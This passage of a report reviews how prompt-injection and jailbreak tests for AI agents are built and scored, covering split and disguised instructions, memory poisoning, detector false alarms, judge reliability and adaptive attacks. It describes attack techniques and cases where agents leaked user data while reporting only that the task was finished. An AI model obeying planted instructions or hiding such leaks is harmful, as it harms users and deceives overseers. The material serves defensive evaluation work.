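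The rates were fairly stable when the experimenters repeated the whole procedure on four models with three random seeds. For the split cases, each model's standard deviation was between 0.7 and 3.8 percentage points. All three repetitions used the same 81 pairs, so they don't show how much the rates would change with different tasks.

### Harmful requests inferred from long texts

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 15 models refuse a harmful request that they have to infer from scattered passages. It distinguishes refusals from failures to put the parts together, either of which can lower the attack success rate. This is a jailbreak test without tools, so its rates don't measure prompt injection. Its 1,200 cases cover 100 requests, each in four forms (one whole and three split) and with three lengths of surrounding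 text.

When the request appeared whole, the models avoided fulfilling it in 100% of cases with no surrounding text and 95% at the longest length, 64,000 tokens. When they had to infer the request, the averages were 55% and 42%. A test needs the whole version at every length because some models get worse at refusing even plain requests in long texts. Gemini-3-flash's rate on whole requests fell from 100% to 55%, and a tester using only split cases might have blamed the splitting for that drop.

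Splitting reduced safety here even without surrounding text, but in the agent tests by Lee and colleagues, split instructions never worked without it. One possible reason is that the user here asked the model to combine the passages. In a prompt injection test, the user asks for something else, and the planted text has to divert the agent from that request.

Fu and colleagues also split harmless requests in the same ways to check whether the models could combine the parts. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of these, but at the longest length it avoided fulfilling only 40% to 53% of the harmful requests. Trouble combining the parts therefore can't explain the results.

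The same control would be useful in an injection suite. If a model has a low attack success rate on split instructions but also fails to combine harmless parts, the low rate reflects a limited ability to read long texts. The next version may read them better and become easier to attack, even if it treats planted instructions the same way.

A model's settings also affect its results. At the longest length, GPT-oss-120b avoided fulfilling 12% of the inferred requests at low reasoning effort and 63% at high effort. A host update that lowers reasoning effort to save money could therefore make the same model less safe.

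### Security logs

Security teams use language models to summarise logs, many of which record text that outsiders can influence. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The attacks had four goals: concealing activity, raising false alarms, leaking information and taking over the output.

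Attacks succeeded at an average rate of 83.4% in the baseline condition and 76.4% when the instruction was split across several entries. Splitting did not raise the success rate, but it is meant to get past filters that examine each entry separately. A combination of input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks reduced attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. A team considering such a combination should measure split cases separately, since they are designed to weaken the input filtering.

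One in five entries in this test set is adversarial, probably a far higher share than in most real logs. The set can show whether a model is vulnerable, but false alarms would make up a much larger share of a filter's alerts in ordinary use than they do on this set.

### Splits across turns and sessions

Jiang and colleagues compared injections spread over several turns with a stock message delivered at once. With the multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 2.1% to 21.5% for GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% for GPT-4o, but only from 41.0% to 43.1% for Gemini 3. These attacks also adapted to the agent, so the rise can't be attributed to splitting alone. Neither kind of injection succeeded against Claude 4.5, but memory poisoning did in 38.8% of cases.

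Tests across sessions need their own controls, because text left over from the first session could produce the same result as a poisoned memory. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) describes a suite of 486 cases in which the host ends the first session, discards the conversation and keeps only the stored state before a new session begins with a clean request. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent stores the malicious content, recalls it, is influenced by it and produces the specified harm. Recording each stage shows developers where a defence stopped the attack.

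*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also removes the original text before the second session. In one of its 288 cases, a remembered rule changes who receives the money from an expense report. Once an agent had stored a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. These rates leave out cases in which the agent never stored the rule, so they overstate how often the whole attack would work. Although the attack is spread across sessions, the agent stores the rule in full, so a good result wouldn't show that an agent can resist an instruction whose parts enter memory separately.

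### How far the evidence reaches

Lee and colleagues tested seven models, none of them Claude or Gemini, and their three environments can't represent every product. Other suites add little evidence. Of the nine benchmarks that *The Devil is in the Context* compares, only StepJack, which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, was built for attacks with several payloads. Adding such attacks to an existing suite usually requires changing its environment, while a tester can encode an existing instruction without changing the rest of the case.

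Even a large public competition did not test most ways of splitting an instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the competition's 41 scenarios, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Each scenario gave the attacker one turn and one place to insert text, so competitors could not spread an instruction across separate items or adapt it during a conversation.

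There is little evidence of split attacks on real users. The Devin case was a demonstration, and obfuscation, the class that includes split instructions, was rare in the incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined. Such attacks may also be harder to recognise afterwards, because an investigator has to find and connect all the parts. A team with limited testing time is still better off starting with whole instructions in every channel and adding a smaller set of split cases for agents that combine material from several outside sources.

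## What do tests with disguised instructions show?

Disguised cases take less work to add to a suite than split ones, but their results are easier to misread. When a disguised instruction has no effect, a filter may have caught it, the model may have ignored it, or the model may have failed to decipher it.

### The families of disguise

Published tests use five broad families:

- Encoding. The instruction is in a code or cipher that the model has to decode.
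- Altered or invisible characters. Look-alike symbols replace some letters, or the text contains characters that a screen doesn't display.
- Hiding by layout. Software can extract the text, but a person looking at the page can't see it, as with the invisible PDF text in Wang's tests.
- Other languages. The instruction is in a different language from the text around it.
- Wording that looks like part of the task. The instruction, or a false claim that serves the same purpose, reads like ordinary business.

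*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) separates disguises by whether they are meant to get past human readers, filters, or the model's own safety training. A suite should record which of these each case targets. Text hidden by layout may fool a person but not a filter that reads the extracted text, so Damianakis and Psounis treat hiding by layout as delivery and leave it out of their obfuscation class.

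The name of a test category can mislead readers about whether its instructions are disguised. BIPIA has a category of attacks named after an encoding, but the instructions are in plain English and tell the model to encode its answer. Resistance to these attacks doesn't show whether a model would resist instructions that are themselves encoded.

Attacks also seldom use a disguise alone. Of 252 obfuscated attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, 248 also used another technique, such as a claim of authority. If a disguised case succeeds and an unrelated plain case fails, the difference may come from the other technique. Each disguised case therefore needs a plain version that is otherwise identical.

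### Noticing the text and acting on it

A model can ignore an injected instruction that a filter missed, and it can also obey one that it recognises as an attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to say whether a web page contained an injection and, in a separate run, to carry out a user's task on the same page. Some models flagged an injection when asked to detect it but followed it when carrying out the task.

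*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested both whether detectors caught 210 plainly worded instructions planted in documents and whether models followed them. With no filter in place, two small Qwen models followed 41% and 43% of the instructions. The attacks that the study's two larger detectors missed worked about as often (38% to 44%) as the attacks they caught (37% to 46%), so a team can't assume that the attacks its filter misses are harmless.

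A suite can separate noticing from acting by running the same goal four times.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Does the model obey this request at all? | Does the filter stop the obvious version? |
| Disguised instruction | Can the model read the disguised version, and does it obey? | Does the attack get through the whole system? |

Suppose the plain version succeeds in 40% of runs without the filter and 2% with it, while the disguised version succeeds in 5% either way. The filter does nothing to lower the disguised version's rate. That attack usually fails because the model rarely decodes or obeys the text, and an update that made the model better at decoding could push the rate towards 40%.

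Two more runs help explain the result. Testers can put harmless text in the same disguise to see whether the filter reacts to the attack or only to the odd characters. They can also ask the model to decode the passage, which shows whether the model can read it.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) shows that whether models obey a disguised instruction depends heavily on whether they can read it. Graves used invisible characters to hide harmless instructions in trivia questions, then checked whether five models gave the hidden answer or the correct one. With no tools and no hint that anything was hidden, the models obeyed at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code, they obeyed between 0% and 11% of the time, depending on the model and the type of character. When the prompt also explained how to decode the text, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of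 model and character type.

An outsider who controls only a document usually can't add decoding instructions to the prompt, so the highest figures measure ability more than everyday risk. The models tested are also older, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. But the low figures are partly due to models being unable to decode the text, and could change if a host update adds a code tool. The models also differed in which kind of invisible character they could decode, so a suite that tests only one kind could make a vulnerable model look safe.

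### How detectors do on disguised text

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors on 405 attacks with altered or invisible characters. They also measured false alarms on 1,472 harmless texts, such as security documentation and discussions of prompt writing, chosen to resemble attacks.

| Detector | Disguised attacks caught | False alarms on harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained for the study | 99% | 47% |
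| DeBERTa-v3, trained for the study | 99% | 38% |
| Word-frequency model, trained for the study | 97% | 41% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 97% | 80% |
| ProtectAI | 91% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 48% | 18% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 32% | 15% |

Disguising attacks with altered characters made little difference to the share that the four ready-made detectors caught. ProtectAI caught 86% of attacks in the ordinary test set and 91% of the disguised ones, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% and 32%. The three detectors trained for the study had seen the same types of disguise in training, so their high scores don't show that they would catch a new type.

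The detectors that caught the most attacks also raised the most false alarms. The harmless texts were designed to resemble attacks, so ordinary traffic would trigger fewer, but false alarms would still be a problem for a company whose staff often discuss security. A simple list of suspicious phrases did worst, catching 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set and flagging 23% of the harmless texts.

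A detector's false-alarm rate on prose poorly predicts its rate inside an agent, which mostly reads records, lists and confirmations. Liu (*Passing the Test You Trained On*, 2026) ran fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs and found false-alarm rates from 0% to over 90%. One detector flagged the message confirming a password change. Another flagged 30% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have blocked 69% of the tasks, because a single alarm is enough to block a task.

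Liu also compared how many undisguised attacks each detector caught when its threshold allowed 1% false alarms. The results suggest that a published score can be a poor guide to choosing a detector. The detector that ranked first on BIPIA caught 95% of attacks there but only 2% in AgentDojo. Its training data included many BIPIA inputs. The best detector on both agent benchmarks caught 82% of attacks on one and 100% on the other, with almost no false alarms. It had been trained on inputs that resemble an agent's tool outputs.

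General-purpose models can also serve as detectors. On the HTML version of the pages in *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% of clean pages and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4%. Their overall accuracy implies that Astra caught about 97% of the injections and Opus about 80%. Each attacked page has a clean copy identical except for the injection, so a detector can't score well by recognising suspicious topics or layouts. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work for the browser company Perplexity, also trained a small detector, which did better than either model.

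Most of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* come from real websites, but the collection probably contains few of the best-disguised ones. A page was included only if a classifier or a list of known phrases flagged it and models then voted that it contained an injection. Text that evaded all of these checks would be missing.

### Fixed disguises in a large jailbreak study

The largest recent comparison of fixed disguises with other attacks concerns jailbreaks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack. Franco counted an attack as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

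| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search over many versions of a request | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive refinement of a single request | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fixed disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5, in 46,956 attempts on each. Each request was tried with six treatments, so the success rates per attempt understate the share of requests vulnerable to at least one. That share is at most about 1% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, which would require every success to involve a different request. The six treatments include splitting and role-play as well as encodings, so the results don't measure the effect of disguise alone.

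The other rows are harder to interpret. The refinement attack covered only about half the requests. Fable 5 left 44% of the search and persuasion attempts unanswered. Among the search attempts each model answered, the success rates were much closer, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco also used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may partly explain its higher rate under persuasion.

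The study tested jailbreaks, so it applies to prompt injection only by analogy. A model that refuses an encoded request for malware because the request is harmful may still obey an encoded instruction to forward a file, since forwarding a file is harmless in itself.

### Attacks that sound like ordinary business

An attack can rely on persuasive wording without unusual characters, and some real attacks needed none. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let outsiders extract data. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the planted email read like routine instructions to a colleague.

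*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) uses a design close to the four-run one, but with ordinary-sounding claims instead of encodings. In one of its 90 cases, a user asks an agent to settle a refund dispute using the amount in the platform's order record. In the submitted evidence, the buyer argues for a larger refund. The experimenters kept the task, the location of the text and the harmful outcome the same, and varied only how the text justified that outcome. The text could simply demand the larger refund, or misstate a policy, a consequence or a fact.

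The table gives the attack success rate per run, averaged over five models. The filter searches tool results for injected text and removes it.

| What the planted text does | No defence | With the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands the outcome | 15.0% | 2.4% | 84% |
| Invents a rule | 21.2% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Predicts a false consequence | 13.7% | 2.7% | 80% |
| Denies that other actions are possible | 19.0% | 3.9% | 79% |
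| Misinterprets a record | 12.4% | 9.5% | 23% |
| Misstates the current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% | 35% |

In a suite containing only demands, the filter would have appeared to stop five attacks in six, but it stopped only about one in three attacks that used false facts. In a closer look at two of the models, the filter completely removed 78% to 85% of the demands but only 26% to 34% of the false facts and misinterpretations. Those that got past it worked about as often as they did with no filter. The filter therefore often failed to detect the disguised instructions, and the models did not make up for it.

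The gap persisted when the experimenters reworded the attacks to be harder to detect, so it doesn't depend on a few telltale phrases. But not every case had a usable attack of every kind, and small differences between rows mean little. None of the five models is among the newest. The user's request in these cases also makes clear which source to trust. Real users often don't do this, and agents might do worse without that help.

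Whether a false fact counts as a prompt injection is open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues count it as one when the text is meant to settle a question that its source has no authority to decide. Under a narrower definition that requires an instruction, most of the entries in the table would be misinformation. A team that adopts the narrower definition still needs to test for false facts somewhere, because the customer loses the same money either way.

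Other detector studies found similar results. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that text detectors for web agents rely on explicit instructions and miss attacks that lack them. Biswas found that three detectors gave very low average scores to harmlessly worded instructions embedded in documents. In Liu's tests, only the detector trained on BIPIA inputs caught more than 39% of instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task.

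Ordinary wording now looks more important than encoding for testing models, though the evidence is indirect because these studies don't run both against the same current models in an injection test. Encodings still matter for testing filters, because attackers use them heavily against a working filter, as the LLMail-Inject submissions showed.

### Which disguised cases to keep

Tests that use encodings or altered characters no longer seem to distinguish the strongest models from one another. A small fixed set is enough to show whether a new version has lost its resistance, and a team should rerun it whenever the host gains a tool that could decode text. The same tests still distinguish detectors, which caught between 32% and 99% of the cases in *PIDS-Bench*. A product that relies on a filter needs a larger set, plus harmless text in the same disguises.

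There is less evidence about other languages. In 24% of the pairs in *BrowseSafe++*, the injection shares no language with its page, usually because an English injection appears on a page in another language. Mixed-language cases are therefore worth including in tests for any agent that browses widely, although the figure doesn't measure how well they work.

Test writers should put most of their effort into wording the disguised instructions to fit the task. Even without a defence, results for the five models in Zhang and colleagues' tests ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, so these cases still distinguish between systems. By contrast, *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest model scores above 97% on several fixed injection tests, though an attacker trained for the purpose could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5.

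Task-like cases take more work to write than encoded ones. A program can encode a thousand existing instructions in seconds, but a false claim has to suit a particular task, come from a plausible source and contradict something the agent can check. Zhang and colleagues designed 111 cases, had two people review each one independently, and kept 90.

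## How is a successful attack recognised and scored?

Testers need a rule for deciding whether an attack worked, and the choice of rule can greatly change the measured success rate. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, applied two rules to the same 258 attack runs. The first counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, which gave a success rate of 21.7%. The second also required the details to match, such as the attacker's address on an email, and gave 1.2%. The first rule overcounted because the user's own task often needed the same tool.

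### Checks on the final state

The most direct method, which AgentDojo uses, is to inspect the environment with ordinary code after the run. This check is deterministic, and a planted instruction can't influence it.

A check detects only the outcomes its writer anticipated. AgentDojo's check counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal, so an agent that tries to obey the attacker but transfers money to the wrong account counts as safe. *Render Before Reading* therefore adds a relaxed score that also counts attempts.

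A check can also raise false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues compared INFUSE's automatic check with its judge and found that the two disagreed on 10.8% of runs. The judge alone flagged a compromise in 3,367 runs, many of them unfinished attacks. The check alone flagged a compromise in 1,022 runs. In the examples of these that the researchers read, the agent had usually done something ordinary, such as writing a file, that happened to match the check's pattern.

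A score is meaningful only if the attack was present for the agent to read. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, a flaw in the host kept 39 of the 43 planted instructions out of the test environment, but the runs went ahead without an error and counted as attacks. Shaw's replacement does not start unless the planted text is somewhere the agent will go while doing the user's task. Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 62.8% on the old benchmark, followed none of the 43 instructions on the new one, although it opened the content containing them in 41 cases. This doesn't show that the model is safe, because the attacks did not adapt to it, and zero successes in 43 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

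### Markers that show how far an attack got

Wang put a unique random string in each planted instruction and had the host search for it in every tool call. The string shows which of four stages the instruction reached:

1. Exposed: a tool returns the string to the agent.
2. Persisted: the agent writes it to memory.
3. Relayed: a second agent reads it from memory.
4. Executed: an agent includes it in an outgoing action, such as an email.

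An outcome check covers only the last stage of an attack. In Wang's tests with visible instructions in PDFs, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Haiku never wrote the string to memory, but GPT-4o-mini wrote it every time, and the second agent, also GPT-4o-mini, read it without acting on it. When DeepSeek replaced GPT-4o-mini as the second agent, the attack succeeded in all three runs. Three runs are very few, but a team that saw only the two zero scores would not have known that the GPT-4o-mini system depended entirely on its second agent to stop the attack.

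The method tracks an exact string, so it can miss attacks that succeed without copying it. A summary might drop the string but keep the attacker's request, or an agent might delete a file for the attacker without copying any text. The method would also wrongly count an agent as compromised if it quoted the string in a warning email. Wang read 22 of the successful runs and found no such mistake, but the undefended text tests alone contain 49 successes.

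### How reliable is a judge?

A judge model can recognise an attempt that leaves no trace, but it makes its own mistakes. INFUSE uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge and instructs it to count a compromise only when planted text affects what the agent does or decides, not when the agent just notices, quotes or reasons about the text.

To test the judge, Nguyen and colleagues had three people label 219 runs without seeing its verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The judge matched the human consensus on about 82% of runs. But the judge and the consensus each flagged only about a quarter of the runs, and random labels at those rates would have matched on about 62%. Kappa was therefore only a little over 0.5.

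| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.85 |
| Committee of three models with the human consensus | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone with the human consensus | 0.53 |

Judging alone, GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs that people considered compromised, and disagreed with the human labels on 13 of the other 151. A committee of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, deciding by majority vote, found about 95% of the compromises.

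These figures come from a sample that was harder than usual, because the researchers deliberately included 100 runs on which the committee members disagreed, so they don't show that INFUSE's average ASR of 19.6% is too low. On a broader sample of 2,996 runs, GPT-4o-mini flagged 19.5% and the committee's majority only 17.6%. The single judge may miss some compromises and wrongly flag others, so its errors could make the average too high or too low.

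Two smaller problems matter for a release gate with a strict limit. When GPT-4o-mini scored 388 runs a second time, it changed about one label in ten. It was also 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards models from its own family than towards others.

Judges do better when the outcome is clear. In *PISmith* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched human judgements on 196 of 200 answers, and all four errors were partial or ambiguous cases that it counted as successes. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that operate Android apps, used a state check to score the clear runs and a judge only for the rest. The judge's verdicts matched human judgements on 92.1% of 76 ambiguous runs.

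### Partial and concealed attacks

Some attacks have more than one part. One AgentDojo goal is to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did only one of the two. An agent that only sends the email still harms the user, so a suite with compound goals should score each part separately.

Scoring methods disagree most about partial success. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored 14,560 runs of one agent host with both a rule-based check and a judge. The two gave similar rates of full success, at 5.6% and 5.3%. But the check found partial success in 2.0% of runs and the judge in 7.3%, because the judge counted cases such as a changed plan or an incomplete action. Ying and colleagues recommend the rule-based check for repeated regression tests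 and the judge for finding runs that a person should review.

The mix of goals also affected the average. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to output a particular string, and the judge counted 35.7% of those runs as full successes. For goals that required an action, such as sending an email, the figure was 2.5%. More than half of all full successes therefore came from less than a tenth of the runs.

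The public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* used a stricter rule in most scenarios: the agent had to take the harmful action and also give the user an answer that did not reveal it. Code checked the action. A judge then scored the visible answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. The organisers removed the attacker's text from the record before the judge read it, which reduced the risk of the injection hijacking the judge.

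The organisers adopted the rule because users tend to see only the final answer. The one successful attack on an undefended GPT-5.6-Terra in Shaw's tests fits this concern, because the agent leaked the data and reported only that it had finished the user's task.

The rule can also change how models compare. The judge passed about 53% of the attempts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, but only 23.7% of those in which Claude Opus 4.5 did. Gemini took the harmful action roughly eight times as often as Claude, but its final ASR was about 17 times as high. A release gate should record concealment separately, because an agent's leak of a user's calendar can't be undone even if the user learns of it.

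### Low scores from agents that do less

Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% attack success rate in INFUSE is misleading because a spending limit of $1 to $3, depending on the task, cut runs short. INFUSE counts an agent as uncompromised if it reaches the limit before acting on the planted text.

Utility can reveal this problem. On clean runs, Sonnet completed 62.5% of the users' tasks, compared with 75.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With only 40 clean runs per model, that difference could be chance, but it is a reason to check the records. Under attack, Sonnet's utility fell to 42.5%. Testers need both utility figures alongside the ASR, because low utility on clean runs suggests an inadequate agent or budget, while a drop under attack suggests that the planted text disrupts the work even when the attacker's goal fails.

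Chen and colleagues separate these cases in MobileWorldSafety by sorting runs into five outcomes. The agent may carry out the attack, carry out part of it, resist and finish the user's task, resist without finishing, or never reach the planted text. They count partial attacks as successes and exclude runs that never reached the text from the ASR. MAI-UI-8B, a small model, never reached it in 53 of 142 runs. Its ASR was 40.4%, but would have been 25.4% if those runs had counted as resistance. The same change would have lowered Gemini-3-Pro's ASR only from 66.9% to 61.3%.

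The five outcomes also show whether a defence still lets the agent finish the user's task. When Chen and colleagues added a safety prompt to Qwen3.5, the number of full or partial attacks fell from 64 to 47. Most of the improvement came from runs in which the agent resisted the attack but didn't finish the task, which rose from 2 to 20. Runs in which it resisted and finished the task rose only from 58 to 60.

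A refusal isn't necessarily a good result either. In an earlier set of 37,836 INFUSE runs, the judge recorded 100 refusals, and in 98 of them the agent did not complete the user's task. Some agents had recognised the attack, but others had believed a false rule or error message in the planted text and stopped work, as an attacker trying to stall the system would want.

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) argues that a single attack success rate also doesn't show whether an attack failed because the model refused or because the host blocked the model's action. If the host blocked it, the model had followed the injected instruction, and a later change to the host's permissions could let the same attack succeed.

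### Ten runs, four scores

The invented example below again uses the email assistant and the planted request for the user's calendar. Each column on the right shows the same ten runs scored by a different rule.

| What the assistant did | Runs | Calendar arrived, user not told | Calendar arrived | Any attempt | Any attempt, among runs that opened the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the calendar and didn't mention it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
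| Sent the calendar and told the user | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tried to send it but mistyped the address | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tried to send it but the host blocked the message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignored the instruction and wrote the summary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noticed the instruction and stopped work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran out of budget before opening the email | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left out |
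| **ASR** | **10** | **2/10 = 20%** | **3/10 = 30%** | **5/10 = 50%** | **5/8 = 63%** |

These scores measure different things, and none of them is wrong. A team that publishes the counts for each outcome lets readers calculate whichever score they need.

### When the judge changes

A new judge may apply the same written rule differently. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for general safety tests, compared two judges on the same 190 conversation turns. GPT-4o classed 12.1% of them as full compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 classed 4.7%. A team that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 between releases would have seen its failure rate fall by more than half without any change in the model under test.

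Changing the judge can reverse how models rank. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A team that changes its judge therefore has to rescore the old version's runs with the new judge before comparing the two versions. This requires full records. Shaw's host saves every tool call with its details and result, any block by a defence, and the agent's final answer, so testers can recalculate most measures without running the agent again. If the planted text never reached the agent, or a necessary detail wasn't recorded, the team has to run the old version again, which is possible only while that version is still available.

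## Are fixed test cases enough?

A fixed suite makes two versions of a product easier to compare because both face the same attacks. In adaptive testing, the attacks change with the system's responses, so two versions rarely face the same text. But a low attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed suite shows only that a system resists the attacks in that suite, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

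### The case for fixed cases

A fixed suite costs little more than the model calls needed to run it, and anyone who has the cases can repeat the test. If one version fails 12 cases and the next fails 30, a better attacker can't explain the difference, because both versions faced the same attacks.

The score from an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested automated attacks on 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo. More capable attacking models wrote more effective injections, while safety-trained ones sometimes refused to write any. A team that upgrades its attacking model between releases may therefore see the ASR rise even if its product hasn't changed. If the attacking model refuses to write injections, the ASR may be low because the product was hardly tested.

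In the same study, attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. A team that runs its adaptive tests on a small model to save money therefore can't assume that the results apply to the large model in its product.

Outsiders often can't repeat an adaptive test. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, point out that most researchers who build adaptive attackers share neither the code nor the attacking model, because others could misuse them. The one open attacker Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce rarely succeeded, even against the previous generation of models. Customers who want to check a developer's claims therefore depend heavily on fixed suites.

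### What fixed cases miss

According to Kurakin and colleagues, the early fixed attacks had stopped working on the newest models by mid-2025. Newer fixed suites can still be useful. INFUSE also uses fixed cases, and its attacks still succeeded about a fifth of the time in 2026. But a fixed suite becomes less informative as developers learn to defend against its attacks.

A defence may also do well on known attacks because it recognises their wording. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study of twelve published defences, found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most.

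*AutoDojo* describes a similar test that takes fewer resources. Its attacker isn't told which defence is running and gets feedback only on whether its attempts succeed. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defences tested kept the stock attack's success rate near zero. Adaptive attacks got past all five except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. Against one filter, the attack success rate rose from zero to 28.0%.

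Adaptive tests can also overstate a system's resistance. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that this can happen when a test leaves out a technique, however well it adapts the ones it includes. In earlier work on image recognition, researchers broke thirteen defences that had already undergone adaptive tests. A claim of adaptive testing is therefore hard to judge without knowing who attacked, what they knew about the system and how many attempts they had.

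### How a competition became a fixed suite

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports the results of a competition among human attackers. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

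The count by scenario is more worrying, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that participants were still finding attacks that worked when the competition ended.

The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They could see the conversation their text would be inserted into, and they knew which action they had to cause. Vendors were also asked to turn off any additional filters. The organisers therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That claim is too strong, because the participants varied in experience and a better attacker might have succeeded more often.

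The organisers then turned the results into a fixed suite, the Gray Swan benchmark. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them all against the 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rarely true.

| Model on which the attacks first worked | ASR against Claude Opus 4.5 | ASR against other models |
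|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% for the more vulnerable models |

The organisers suggest that the attacks that beat resistant models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The first row is based on only 44 attacks, but the pattern holds across the rest of the results.

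The source of a suite's attacks therefore affects how hard the suite is. Most attacks in the benchmark come from the more vulnerable models, which helps explain why only 2.5% of them worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A team that collects attacks on a weak model and runs them on a strong one will probably get a low ASR and learn little from it.

A new model also has an advantage on this kind of suite. The benchmark's attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added after the competition. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more resistant, but part of the improvement could come from the choice of attacks, because participants had developed some of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

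Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them, even on the model where the attacks had first succeeded. At least 50% worked again on the Claude and GPT models, about the same share as on several weaker models.

By autumn 2026, old attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time when reused against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues take this as a sign that testing by people may be close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best systems. But the result shows only that the fixed suite is nearly saturated, since people attacking the new models directly might still succeed.

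### Programs that attack

OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses before release. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defending models for resisting them and completing their original tasks. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of the competition's scenarios, which differed from those used in training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%.

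The gap is large, but it may not be a fair measure of skill, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on each side. If the human figure comes from the original competition, the human attackers also had less opportunity, since GPT-5.1 joined only for the last wave and drew fewer attempts than the other models. Even so, the 84% shows that they had missed many of GPT-5.1's weaknesses.

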